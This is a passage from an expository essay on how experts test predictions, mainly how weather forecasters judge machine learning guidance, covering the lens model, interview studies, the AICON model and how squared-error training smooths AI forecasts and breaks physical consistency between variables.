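Experts often test an idea by imagining it step by step. One officer in the 1988 study found a driver trapped in a crashed car with no working doors. The standard method was to pry the metal apart with a hydraulic tool, but he saw that the roof supports were already severed. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including how to angle the lift and support the driver's back. He went through these steps in his mind at least twice before giving the order, and the rescue worked.

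A forecaster can test a prediction in much the same way, by working out how the weather would get from the present readings to the predicted value. Suppose it is 11 °C under low cloud at nine in the morning and the guidance predicts 22 °C by three in the afternoon. The air would have to warm by about 1.8 °C an hour. If the cloud holds the temperature at 11 °C until noon, the air would have to warm by about 3.7 °C an hour after that. The forecaster can then ask whether the cloud will clear early enough for the air to reach 22 °C, which is a narrower question than whether the prediction looks right.

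The forecaster next looks for a cause that would reconcile the prediction with the readings. Satellite images might show the cloud thinning to the west, with clear sky due over the town by ten. That would support the 22 °C, and the forecaster can check it, because the explanation is wrong if the sky is still grey at eleven. An explanation that gives the forecaster nothing further to observe, such as "the model may have picked up something", is little help because it could excuse any forecast.

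Experts can also miss an important detail when they imagine how a plan will go. An officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. He considered a harness and then a strap, pictured how his crew would attach each one, and rejected both as too dangerous. He chose a firefighter's ladder belt, which they could fasten from behind. But the belt was made to fit over a heavy protective coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer had not compared the options side by side, and he only later thought of the best one, which was to secure her with a simple rope.

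### Adjusting the prediction or setting it aside

When the operator expects 32 and the model forecasts 28, the right response depends on why they differ. Suppose the operator's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the model's have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the two are independent. The difference between the two estimates should then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8 units. The gap of 4 units is 2.2 times as large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 3% of the time.

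If the operator has checked the instruments and still believes both estimates are sound, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its squared error:

combined estimate = (28 / 1² + 32 / 1.5²) / (1 / 1² + 1 / 1.5²) ≈ 29.2

This is an adjustment of 1.2 units towards the operator's expectation. But suppose the operator finds that the model's temperature input stopped updating before the digester cooled. The typical error of 1 unit no longer applies to this forecast. Averaging is sensible when two numbers differ because of ordinary error, but here it would carry the fault into the final estimate. The operator should set the forecast aside and work with 32, at the edge of the acceptable band.

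The order of the steps matters because the formula assumes independent errors, and an operator who has already seen the forecast no longer has an independent estimate.

### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for a judgement, coherence (its parts fit together logically) and correspondence (it matches the world). A forecaster can test coherence by comparing a predicted air temperature with the predicted dew point, and correspondence by comparing yesterday's forecast with the temperature that followed.

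Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who studies airline crews, applied the distinction to pilots. A pilot who judges the distance to a runway by looking out the window relies on several imperfect cues and aims directly at correspondence. In cloud, the pilot has only the instruments. They are very accurate, but what they mean depends on the flight system's mode, so the pilot achieves correspondence mainly through coherence, by checking whether the settings and readings are consistent with each other.

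An accident near Strasbourg in 1992 shows how a small inconsistency can matter. The pilots of an Airbus A320 probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. With the system in a different mode, their setting of "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead, and the aircraft hit a mountain several miles before the airport. The two quantities are related. At a ground speed of 150 knots, which is about 15,200 feet per minute, an angle of 3.3 degrees gives

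descent rate = 15,200 × tan(3.3°) ≈ 880 feet per minute

The commanded rate was almost four times the rate that matched the intended angle. A pilot who knew roughly what the rate should be could have noticed the conflict on the instruments without seeing the ground.

Such checks take time. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, 93 regional airline pilots worked through six scenarios, looking up information until they could give a diagnosis and a decision. Under time pressure, they looked up much less information and their diagnoses were much less accurate, especially when the information conflicted. It made no difference whether the first information came from an automated system or another source. A forecaster in a severe storm outbreak would also most need the check when information conflicts and time is short.

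A coherent prediction can mislead even an expert who has plenty of time. The forecast that put a well-formed storm 300 km too far east was coherent but did not match the actual weather.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist whose work influenced Hammond, studied how people use several imperfect cues to judge something they cannot observe directly. In his lens model, the cues stand between the true value and the person's judgement, like a lens between an object and its image. Each cue has two weights, one for its relation to the true value and one for how the person uses it.

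Suppose a forecaster predicts the overnight minimum temperature from the evening dew point and the cloud cover. Moist air and cloud both tend to keep the night warmer. Suppose also that all quantities are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that dew point and cloud cover are uncorrelated over these nights.

| Cue | Weight in the actual weather | Weight in the forecaster's judgement |
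|---|---|---|
| Evening dew point | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cloud cover | 0.5 | 0.2 |

This forecaster relies too much on the dew point and too little on the cloud. To see what that costs, split the true minimum into the part that a weighted sum of the cues can predict and a remainder, and split the judgements in the same way. Because the remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, the correlation between judgement and truth has just two terms:

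rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the forecaster's accuracy, measured as that correlation. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the true minimum, and Rₛ measures how well such a sum can reproduce the forecaster's judgements. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how well the forecaster's weights match those that best predict the true minimum. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the forecaster has useful knowledge that the weighted sum leaves out, such as how cloud and wind act together.

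With uncorrelated cues, Rₑ = √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78 and Rₛ = √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.82. The match G is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.78 × 0.82), or about 0.90. If C is zero, the accuracy is 0.58. Correcting the weights so that G = 1 would raise it to 0.64. Applying the wrong weights with perfect consistency, so that Rₛ = 1, would raise it to 0.70. In this example the forecaster loses more accuracy by treating similar evenings differently than by misjudging the importance of cloud. However, some of the apparent inconsistency may reflect knowledge that the two weights don't capture. With C = 0.3, the second term adds about 0.11 to the accuracy, and a forecaster who mechanically applied the weights would lose that gain.

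In a hail forecasting experiment published in 1989, Thomas Stewart and colleagues gave meteorologists limited information about each storm. A simple weighted sum of that information closely approximated the meteorologists' forecasts and captured most of their skill. The meteorologists were not necessarily adding up weights in their heads, because a weighted sum can also closely match the judgements of someone who reasons about causes, especially when the experiment supplies only a few cues.

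Accuracy also depends on things outside the forecaster's control. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, cite work by Stewart and Lusk that divides forecasting performance into seven components. Two of these are how predictable the environment is (Rₑ in the lens model) and how faithfully the information system represents it. A dirty humidity sensor, for example, is a failure of the information system that would make even a forecaster with perfect weights less accurate.

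A machine learning prediction is one more cue for the expert. If the model computed its forecast largely from the same dew point and cloud cover readings, a forecaster who adds it to an estimate based on those readings counts them twice.

### What experts have learned, and where it fails them

Any beginner can memorise the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out", but it is harder to recognise when a roof is about to collapse. At a plastics factory, firefighters reported that one section of the roof felt spongy. Because all roofs can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, the officer went up to feel it himself, and then ordered his crew off. At a chemical plant, another officer used water to cool the storage tanks and switched to foam only when the heat waves and steam showed that the tanks were unlikely to explode. Klein and colleagues suggest that a novice might have started with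 foam, or used both at once and made the foam useless by diluting it.

These contrasts are plausible, but the study did not test them. Every officer had at least 12 years' experience, so the officers and researchers had to imagine the novices. Training research offers some more direct support. According to Zellner and colleagues, Sanders and Ritzman found that teaching people to gather and analyse contextual data improved their forecasts more than technical training alone. For a mill operator, this would mean learning to ask about the wood supply and recent repairs, as well as learning what the model's error statistics mean.

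Experience is a weaker guide in rare conditions. In the 1988 study, a fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They brought in consultants and compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points. In all the other incidents combined, officers compared options at only 10 of 134 decision points. A rare situation is more dangerous when it looks like a common one, as the basement fire did at first, because an expert may then apply a familiar expectation with full confidence.

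Experts can predict somewhat better when they deliberately compare a case with past ones. Zellner and colleagues describe a method by Green and Armstrong in which experts list analogous cases and rate how similar each is to the present one. The method raised the accuracy of their predictions about decisions in eight conflicts from 32% to 46%.

Experts also need feedback to learn when to doubt a model. The officer who watched the smoke learned within a minute whether his hose was in the right place. A mill operator may wait hours for the final kappa number, and by then other settings have changed. The operator's own response can also obscure whether the forecast was right. Suppose the model forecasts 34, the operator corrects the cook, and the pulp comes out at 30. The forecast was right if the correction lowered kappa by 4 units, but 3 units too high if it lowered kappa by only 1. An operator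 who does not know how much the correction lowered kappa cannot tell from the result whether to have doubted the model.

Correlated cues make wrong weights hard to notice. For a forecaster who uses the dew point and ignores cloud, the match G would be 0.77 with the uncorrelated cues in the table. If the cues had a correlation of 0.9, so that moist evenings were nearly always cloudy, and their relative weights in the weather stayed the same, G would be 0.98. The forecaster's record would look excellent and give no reason to pay attention to cloud. On the rare moist evening with a clear sky, the forecast would be too warm, and the forecaster might reject a correct model prediction as too cold. Adding more cues that rise and fall together does not solve this problem and mainly makes the forecaster more confident.

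### Can experts report how they reason?

Much of this evidence comes from experts' accounts of their own thinking, and people can construct a sensible story after the event. Thirteen of the 32 fire incidents were more than a year old when the officers were interviewed. Klein and colleagues tried to limit one kind of bias by asking first about rules and deliberate comparisons, and they accepted other descriptions only when the officers could not give any. Officers who reported immediate recognition therefore did so even though the questions favored other answers. However, the researchers sometimes had to suggest options an officer could have considered, and they did not formally measure whether different people would have coded the interviews alike. They regard introspection as an indirect measure and a source of hypotheses.

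False memories are a particular problem for research on consistency checks because they can lead interviewers to record comparisons that experts never made. In a flight simulation study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. For example, a pilot might recall several signs of an engine fire when the cockpit had displayed only one.

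Experts who think aloud during the task rely less on memory. Cains and colleagues used this method in their interviews about AI guidance, asking forecasters to say whatever went through their minds without analysing or justifying it. A record of these comments can show that a forecaster mentioned the dew point before the model's forecast. But experts can't report recognition they are unable to put into words, as with the officer who ordered his crew out of the house without knowing why, so a forecaster who doesn't mention a cue may still have used it.

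Process tracing records behaviour, such as which screens an operator opens, in what order and for how long. If the log has no record of the operator opening the temperature trend, a later claim to have checked the forecast against it is doubtful. But researchers can't tell from the log what an operator concluded from a trend that was open for twenty seconds.

Changing a cue experimentally can give better evidence of whether forecasters use it. Researchers could show forecasters two versions of the same evening, identical except for the dew point, with enough other cases in between that they don't remember the first. If the forecasts stay the same across many such pairs, the dew point probably had little influence, however often the forecasters mentioned it. A difference would show that the dew point mattered, but would not by itself show whether a forecaster reasoned about moisture or recognised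 a familiar kind of evening.

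## What weather forecasters do with machine learning guidance

Cains and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters, each from a different National Weather Service office, who thought aloud as they looked at guidance products they had never seen before. The interviews therefore show how experts judge guidance before they have any experience of it. They took place online between October 2021 and May 2022 and usually lasted about an hour and a half. The forecasters had between 1 and 29 years' service, with a median of 16.

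Seven of the forecasters reviewed the hail guidance. The other nine reviewed guidance on storm type from a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns by passing small filters over a map. For each storm in a physics-based simulation, the network gives the probability that the storm is a supercell (a storm with a lasting, rotating updraft), part of an organised line of storms, or disorganised. Forecasters care about the type because each type brings different hazards. Both products interpret the output of physics-based simulations and do not replace the simulations.

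Each forecaster first saw a slide with basic background and an example forecast, and rated the guidance from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). After sorting six more items of information, the forecaster rated it again. The interviewers told ten forecasters that the guidance was AI or machine learning, and told the other six only that it was new. The label made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

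Before the interview, the forecasters recalled a recent severe weather event that was hard to forecast and said which of 20 features of guidance they considered essential. At least half of them chose the same seven features both for learning a new product and for using it on shift. Three concerned past performance: how the guidance scores, how its scores compare with other guidance's, and how it fails. The other four were comparing the guidance with observations, interacting with it, knowing its input variables, and sampling the product to see the inputs behind an output. A forecaster would use most of these four in a consistency check.

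### Comparing new guidance with a conceptual model

A forecaster's conceptual model is their understanding of how storms form and develop. Several forecasters applied theirs as soon as they saw the first slide. Forecaster 10 thought the storms evolved as expected and saw nothing that set off "alarm bells". Forecaster 1 compared the probabilities of different storm types in the same area. The probability of a line of storms was very high from Alabama to north-eastern Louisiana, so the forecaster pictured a line with perhaps a supercell embedded here or there, which is not unusual. Forecaster 4 struggled to interpret the "disorganised" category, so could not compare it with anything.

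The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three forecasters declined to rate the hail guidance because they knew too little about it, and those who gave ratings of 3 or less also said they knew too little. Forecasters who gave 4 to 6 said that the guidance matched their conceptual models and looked realistic. Those who gave 7 or more also said it matched their models, and added that the storm-type guidance filled an operational need. The hail guidance did not, since it resembled a product they already had.

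Forecasters have good reason to try a product that addresses an unmet need, but the need is not evidence that the product's forecasts are right. A rating of 8 may therefore reflect both how accurate they think the product is and how much they want help with a hard problem.

The match with a conceptual model is better evidence, but still limited, because the network only labels storms produced by the physics-based simulation, which can produce realistic storms in the wrong place. Forecaster 10, who gave an 8, also said that guidance that didn't fit the conceptual model could still be right.

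### An unexpected supercell

Forecaster 5 noticed a supercell behind the leading line of storms, an unusual place for one. A line of storms usually leaves rain-cooled air near the ground behind it, and cool air does not easily feed a strong new updraft. Instead of rejecting the guidance, the forecaster wanted to know its inputs and look at them one by one, starting with updraft helicity. This quantity measures how strongly the rising air in a storm rotates:

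UH = ∫ w ζ dz, from z = 2 km to z = 5 km

Here w is the upward speed of the air, ζ is its spin about a vertical axis, and z is height. If the air rises at 10 m/s with a spin of 0.005 per second throughout the 3,000 m layer, then UH = 10 × 0.005 × 3,000 = 150 m²/s², which suggests a rotating storm. With a speed of 5 m/s and a spin of 0.001 per second, UH would be only 15 m²/s².

If the forecaster finds a value of 15, the label "supercell" conflicts with the simulated storm, and the network is probably wrong. If the value is 150, the label fits the simulated storm, and the forecaster should ask why the simulation produced a rotating storm there. The simulation may have kept the air behind the line too warm. If the real line has already passed some weather stations, the forecaster can check this against their temperatures. If those have dropped by 8 °C and the simulated temperature by only 2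 °C, the forecaster has good reason to doubt the supercell.

Forecaster 9 wanted to know the inputs in order to skip some checks, although the same knowledge can lead another forecaster to check more. If the guidance already combined wind shear with the energy available to storms, the forecaster would not need to check all the other parameters separately. This would save time, but it would also remove a chance to notice that one of those parameters was wrong.

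Forecasters have limited time to examine guidance. They told Cains and colleagues that they have to "pick and choose" among too many sources and cannot study how a product works during a major event. Forecaster 1 wanted training on how the probabilities are derived before the storm season, rather than having to learn this on the day of a severe storm.

### What raised the ratings

The forecasters sorted the additional information as follows. "Second simulation" refers to a test in which developers applied the storm-type network to a simulation system whose data had not been used to train it.

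| Information | Forecasters who saw it | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Modelling technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second simulation (storm type) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
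| Comparison with the national hail outlook | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The published counts for training add up to 14 instead of 16. Of the 94 judgements in the table, 71 raised trustworthiness and only three lowered it. Both products may have been good, or forecasters may think better of almost any product once someone explains it to them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it included no poor product for comparison.

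The interactive display let forecasters follow the storms and the simulated fields hour by hour. All nine found the guidance more trustworthy after using it. Their reasons included storms appearing where and when they expected, and predictions that were internally consistent and made meteorological sense. Forecasters can make more of these consistency checks with a sequence of maps than with a single map. For example, a storm that is a supercell at 6 p.m., disorganised at 7 and a supercell again at 8 would look doubtful in sequence, although each map might look reasonable by itself.

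The forecasters disagreed most about the second simulation. The developers had trained the network on one simulation system, WRF, and then applied it to another, the HRRR, without retraining it. This made two forecasters cautious, because they were concerned that the network might label storms incorrectly. Four others found the guidance more trustworthy, partly because the storms were in sensible places given the rest of the HRRR output. But the HRRR itself determines where the storms are, so their location is no evidence that the network labels them correctly.

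Forecasters also had mixed reactions to the network being trained on storm images that people had labelled. Several found this reassuring, but others knew how hard storms are to classify. Forecaster 16 expected the labellers to disagree and some labels to be inconsistent, and a network trained on such labels may reproduce the inconsistency.

The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9 out of 10, and most were 7 or higher. Forecaster 2 gave a final rating of 8 but still wanted personal experience with the guidance, because machine learning "can get spurious results". Forecaster 14 said that using a product once or twice would not be enough.

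Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops in at least three phases, which can overlap. Forecasters first see the product and its description, then explore it and its past cases outside their forecasting duties, and finally watch how it performs in live weather. The interviews covered only the first phase. Experience in the later phases can teach forecasters how to correct for a model's errors. Forecaster 14 described knowing a favourite model's weaknesses well enough to allow for them.

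### Are familiar inputs a good reason for trust?

The five forecasters whose opinion of the hail guidance improved after they saw its inputs recognised the variables and considered them reasonable, and some would have used similar variables themselves. Seeing the inputs did not change the other two forecasters' opinions. Their reasons included not knowing how sensitive the model was to each input and thinking that it would be more helpful to see the actual product.

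Familiar inputs have some value as evidence because a forecaster can check them. If the guidance depends on a simulated dew point of 20 °C but nearby stations report 16 °C, a forecaster who knows that the dew point is an input has a specific reason to doubt the hail probability. A model limited to variables with a known role in hail also has fewer accidental correlations to learn. It can still learn a wrong relation between relevant variables, as a kappa model might from operators' dosing habits.

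However, a list of inputs does not show what the model does with them. Suppose two simple models estimate the chance of severe hail from the same two variables. One is CAPE, the energy available to rising air, in joules per kilogram. The other is wind shear, the change in wind between the ground and a height of 6 km, in metres per second. Each model computes a score z and converts it into a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ):

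First model: z = −3 + 0.001 × CAPE + 0.05 × shear

Second model: z = −1 + 0.001 × CAPE − 0.05 × shear

With a CAPE of 2,000 and a shear of 20, z is 0 in both models and both give a 50% chance of hail. If the shear rises to 30, the first model's probability rises to 62% and the second's falls to 38%. Strong shear helps storms to organise and rotate, so the second model's response to shear is in the wrong direction. A forecaster who saw only the inputs and today's output could not tell the two models apart.

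When the guidance uses familiar inputs, any errors in those values also affect the forecaster's own estimate. Familiar inputs therefore give forecasters good reason to think they can check the guidance, but only weak reason to think it is correct. The objection about sensitivity was sound.

### What the interviews leave open

The samples are small, so the range of reasons forecasters gave is more informative than the counts. Five of the seven forecasters who saw the hail inputs found the list reassuring. If those seven were a random sample, that result would be compatible with about 29% to 96% of all forecasters finding such a list reassuring. For past scores, the result was 14 out of 16, which gives a range of about 62% to 98%. Cains and colleagues chose interviews to learn how forecasters reason, and they warn against using the results as a checklist.

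The ratings also record only what forecasters said about trust, not what they did. The interviewers worked at the same research institute as the products' developers, which may have encouraged polite answers, although the developers took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Cains and colleagues suggest comparing their results with forecasters' behaviour in training and live operations.

Nobody tested whether the ratings tracked accuracy, which matters most for appropriate reliance. A test could show forecasters 40 archived storms, 20 that the network labelled correctly and 20 that it did not. If a forecaster accepted 16 of the correct labels and 14 of the wrong ones, the conceptual model would be little help in telling them apart. It would be a useful check if the forecaster accepted the same 16 but only 6 of the wrong ones. The forecaster could rate the guidance 8 and give the same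 explanation in either case.

### Forecasters' views of machine learning in general

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined answers from these 16 forecasters with interviews about coastal fog held with 13 others between December 2022 and July 2023. Twelve of the 29 had reviewed a product without hearing it described as AI, and none thought worse of it when the interviewers told them. Several cared mainly about how well a product performed, and some expected machine learning to be better. One of these associated it with being "newer, better, shinier", but admitted this was probably the wrong way to think about it.

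No interviewee said they opposed the use of machine learning in forecasting. Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part, or may not have felt comfortable saying they were opposed.

*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a survey at the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment, held at the Hazardous Weather Testbed. The survey found few differences between how participants judged machine learning products and other guidance, although researchers often attribute forecasters' apparent hesitancy about machine learning to its opaque methods. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed on what makes a new product succeed in operations. The survey is weak evidence about the whole profession, because people who attend an event for testing new tools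 may be more open to them than other forecasters.

The forecasters in the fog interviews reviewed a prototype based on FogNet, a neural network that predicts low visibility up to 24 hours ahead. Its developers arranged up to 384 maps of input variables into five groups based on physics: wind; turbulence and humidity; lower-atmosphere temperature and moisture; surface moisture; and sea temperature (Tissot, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning for Coastal Fog Predictions and the AI2ES National AI Institute*). In tests on data from 2018 to 2020, FogNet detected 54% of fog events, and half of its fog forecasts were false alarms.

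With so many false alarms, even an imperfect check on individual forecasts would be useful. Fog often forms at sea when moist air moves over colder water, but only if the air's dew point is above the water temperature. If the forecast dew point is 12 °C and the water is at 18 °C, this kind of fog is unlikely. Suppose 60% of false alarms and 5% of correct fog forecasts fail such checks. A failure would then raise the probability of a false alarm from 50% to 92%, and a pass would lower it to about 30%.

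One fog forecaster told the interviewers that good scores are useful but not enough without "a bit of a peek under the hood", and thought that seeing the "ingredients" of a forecast, and what the model was picking up on, could build trust. Another worried that people would come to trust a model and then use it in conditions outside its training data. Because the laws of physics do not constrain it, the model might fail there more badly than a physics-based one, so this forecaster would prefer a physics-based model for extremes.

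Several forecasters mistakenly thought that machine learning models keep learning from their errors, although developers usually train a model once and may retrain it from time to time. A forecaster who believes this might stop correcting for a known fault, assuming that the model has fixed it. One forecaster expected the guidance to be free of human bias, even though people choose the training data and sometimes label it by hand.

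Forecasters and developers may also mean different things by "trustworthy". In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked over 25 forecasters to explain this and related terms. In their preliminary results, forecasters emphasised personal experience, the user interface and how guidance fits into their decisions and communication. The research literature on AI concentrated on technical matters such as performance and development methods.

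### After AI weather models entered operations

The interviews and the 2021 survey predate the operational use of AI models that forecast the whole atmosphere. Forecasters in the later fog interviews already mentioned two such models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, and had more reservations than those in the earlier interviews. These models compute winds, temperatures and pressures themselves, so forecasters can no longer assume that a physics-based simulation has kept these quantities consistent. An interviewee in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) recalls forecasters at a workshop rejecting such a model for its lack of physical consistency.

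Developers have begun to respond to forecasters' standards. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), which describes the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, acknowledges that strong overall scores are not enough for trust, since forecasters also value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns. It therefore presents individual cases, including a record-breaking snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025. The AI model predicted the storm ten days ahead, earlier than the centre's physics-based model, even though the training data contained no clear parallel. This is a counterexample to the view that machine learning cannot predict extremes, but it is a single case that the developers selected.

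The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, gave its forecasters much longer to judge an AI model. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, also called AICON, which learned from data produced with ICON, the service's physics-based global model. AICON began running around the clock in September 2025, and forecasters then compared it with ICON and other models almost daily. It became fully operational on 2 March 2026, and the service now uses its forecasts when preparing weather warnings.

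The forecasters mainly examined forecasts for Germany and Central Europe up to three days ahead. They found AICON useful and very similar in quality to ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure. It often reproduced local peaks in rainfall, including those caused by mountains, though it sometimes exaggerated the terrain's influence. It handled rain along weather fronts better than rain from convective storms. It tended to underestimate strong winds and to produce smoother maps than ICON.

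Measurements support the last two observations. Göcke and colleagues found less fine-scale variation in AICON's forecasts than in ICON's. Both models underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026, AICON by more than ICON.

AICON's training helps to explain this, because it penalises the square of each error. Suppose one of two neighbouring towns will have a wind of 30 m/s and the other 10 m/s, and each town is equally likely to get the stronger wind. A forecast that picks one town for the stronger wind has no error if it is right and a total squared error of 20² + 20² = 800 if it is wrong, for an average of 400. A forecast of 20 m/s for both towns always has a total of 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither town will have a wind of 20 m/s. A forecaster who knows this can treat a moderate wind on the map as a possible sign of a stronger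 one nearby.

The evaluation shows that experienced forecasters can recognise a model's general weaknesses in daily use, but not how well they judged individual forecasts, because the service did not apply objective, quantitative measures to their assessments. Agreement between AICON and ICON was also limited evidence that either forecast was right, since AICON starts from ICON's estimate of the current weather.

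Forecasters had worried that machine learning guidance might change erratically from one run to the next. Göcke and colleagues compared AICON with ICON using the flip-flop index, which looks at successive forecasts for the same time. Whenever a new forecast is further from the final value than the previous one was, the difference between the two forecasts is added to the index. AICON had the lower index, meaning steadier forecasts, for wind speed, humidity, surface pressure and rain. Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters may find a steadier model more trustworthy.

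A steady forecast can still be consistently wrong. Suppose the wind on Saturday turns out to be 20 m/s. One model forecasts 14, 15, 16 and 17 m/s on successive days and scores 0 on the index, because it never moves away from the final value. Another forecasts 19, 22, 19 and 20 m/s. Its second forecast is further off than its first, so it scores 3. The steadier model has an average error of 4.5 m/s, compared with 1 m/s for the other.

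In forecasts more than about 72 hours ahead, AICON predicts unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coastlines, always at the same points. The amount of rain and the number of points increase with the length of the forecast. Forecasters would not easily notice this fault within their usual three-day range. Checking whether successive forecasts are steady would not easily reveal it either, because the false rain shrinks towards the true value as the day approaches, so the flip-flop index may stay at zero. A forecaster who compared several long forecasts could notice the fault, because real rain would not return to the same few points in every kind of weather.

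## Whether AI weather forecasts keep variables consistent, and whether that matters

For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Anya Martin and Cindy Lin interviewed 18 US forecasters and meteorologists in the summers of 2025 and 2026. One interviewee, the head of a private weather company, described a workshop where forecasters told a researcher who had worked on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, that they couldn't use it because there was "no physical consistency". The researcher asked which metrics they were interested in and offered to optimise the model for those.

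The account is second-hand and gives the forecasters' reasoning in only a sentence or two. Their full argument is probably that the atmosphere obeys certain relations between variables, so a forecast that breaks those relations must be wrong somewhere and nobody should use it.

The atmosphere obeys conservation laws and hard limits, but balances such as the geostrophic one hold only approximately, so a forecast can depart from them a little and still be right. Even established physics-based models have trouble closing their energy budgets, as McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) note in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of AI and physics-based models supported by the World Meteorological Organization.

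A forecast that breaks a strict relation contains an error, provided its values are meant to describe one state of the atmosphere at one time. But every forecast has errors, so containing one is a poor reason to discard it. If a model predicts −0.1 mm of rain, which breaks a hard limit, the forecaster can read the value as zero and lose nothing. A temperature prediction that is five degrees too low may ruin the day's forecast, even if the predicted dew point and pressure are consistent with it and no relation is broken.

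McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared forecasts of temperature about 5.5 km above the ground. ECMWF's physics-based model did better than those of the other weather centres, and several AI models, including the Canadian, Japanese and American ones, had errors similar to ECMWF's. A forecaster who rejected these AI models on principle might therefore go back to a physics-based model with larger errors on this measure. However, part of the AI models' advantage comes from the way developers train them, and the same training can make their forecasts inconsistent.

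### Why training blurs a forecast

Most AI weather models contain no equation linking pressure to wind. They learn such relations from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that contains them because it combines observations with a physics-based model. But training to minimise squared error favours forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes, as in AICON's wind forecasts.

Suppose the wind at noon is equally likely to be 10 m/s from the west or 10 m/s from the east. The two wind vectors average to zero, so the best forecast of the vector is zero. If the model also forecasts wind speed, the best forecast is 10 m/s, because the speed is the same in both outcomes. Training therefore favours a wind vector of zero together with a speed of 10 m/s, although no real wind can have both.

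Each number is the best estimate of its own variable, but together they describe weather that cannot occur. The conflict means that the model cannot predict the wind direction, though a forecaster who noticed it might conclude that the model was faulty.

On a map, the same effect weakens whatever the model cannot place accurately. Suppose the true pattern at some scale has amplitude A, the forecast pattern has amplitude a, and the correlation between them is r. The average squared error is proportional to

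a² + A² − 2raA

which is smallest when a = rA. If the model places large weather systems well, with r = 0.9, it does best by giving them 90% of their true strength. For small features with r = 0.3, the best strength is 30%. The error is then 0.91A², compared with 1.4A² for a forecast that gives those features their full strength. The realistic map scores worse because it pays once for putting a storm in the wrong place and again for leaving it out of the right one, which meteorologists call the double penalty. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of test cases for forecasting models, make the same criticism of the usual scores, which reward AI models for smooth fields.

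Averaging preserves some relations. If a layer of air is 20 m thicker for each degree of warming in every possible outcome, the average thickness and average temperature follow the same rule. The geostrophic formula also holds for the averages, at a given air density, because the wind is proportional to the pressure difference. Average rainfall cannot be negative, since every possible amount is zero or more.

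But averaging can break a curved relation. Suppose the air will be saturated tomorrow at either 0 °C or 20 °C, again with equal chances. Its vapour pressure will be about 611 or 2,333 Pa, which average to 1,472 Pa. At the average temperature of 10 °C, air is saturated at only 1,226 Pa, so the averaged forecast has a relative humidity of 120%. Uncertainty alone could cause that impossible value, but negative rain or a large geostrophic imbalance needs another explanation, such as incomplete learning or inconsistent training data.

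### Who needs consistent variables

The owner of a wind turbine that turns to face the wind mainly needs to know the wind's speed. In the example above, the speed forecast of 10 m/s is exactly right, and the zero vector does no harm. Insisting on consistency could even make the forecast less useful. If software computed the speed from the averaged vector, the two would agree, but the speed would be zero and the owner would expect no power.

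An air-quality model needs both values, because the wind vector carries smoke away and the wind speed affects how much the air near the ground mixes. A 10 m/s wind carries smoke 108 km east or west in three hours. Given a vector of zero and a speed of 10 m/s, the model would mix the smoke vigorously but leave it over the town, which would not happen with either an east or a west wind.

A flood model can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a river basin has no snow on the ground and faces two equally likely outcomes: 40 mm of precipitation at −2 °C, or a dry day at 6 °C. The average forecast is 20 mm at 2 °C. A flood model that treats precipitation above freezing as rain would send 20 mm of water towards the river. But neither outcome would put any rain in the river that day, because the precipitation would either fall as snow or not fall at all. Each average is reasonable on its own, but the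 flood forecast is wrong because it combines them.

Air-quality, flood and ocean models often assume that their weather inputs are physically consistent. If they are not, the company head in Martin and Lin's interviews asked, "do we make all of those models AI too?" He also described an AI forecast that combined 80 degrees Fahrenheit with two feet of snow. Another interviewee said that AI weather models had so far served mainly consumers. Martin and Lin connect this to the lack of physical consistency. That is plausible, since someone deciding whether to take an umbrella rarely needs several variables to be consistent. But their interviews cannot separate this cause from others, such as technology companies having consumer products in which to put the forecasts.

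The forecasters' objection is therefore strongest when they have to pass a forecast on to another model or explain how a storm will develop. It is weaker when a customer needs only one number and the AI model has a good record of predicting it.

### Measurements of smoothing and balance

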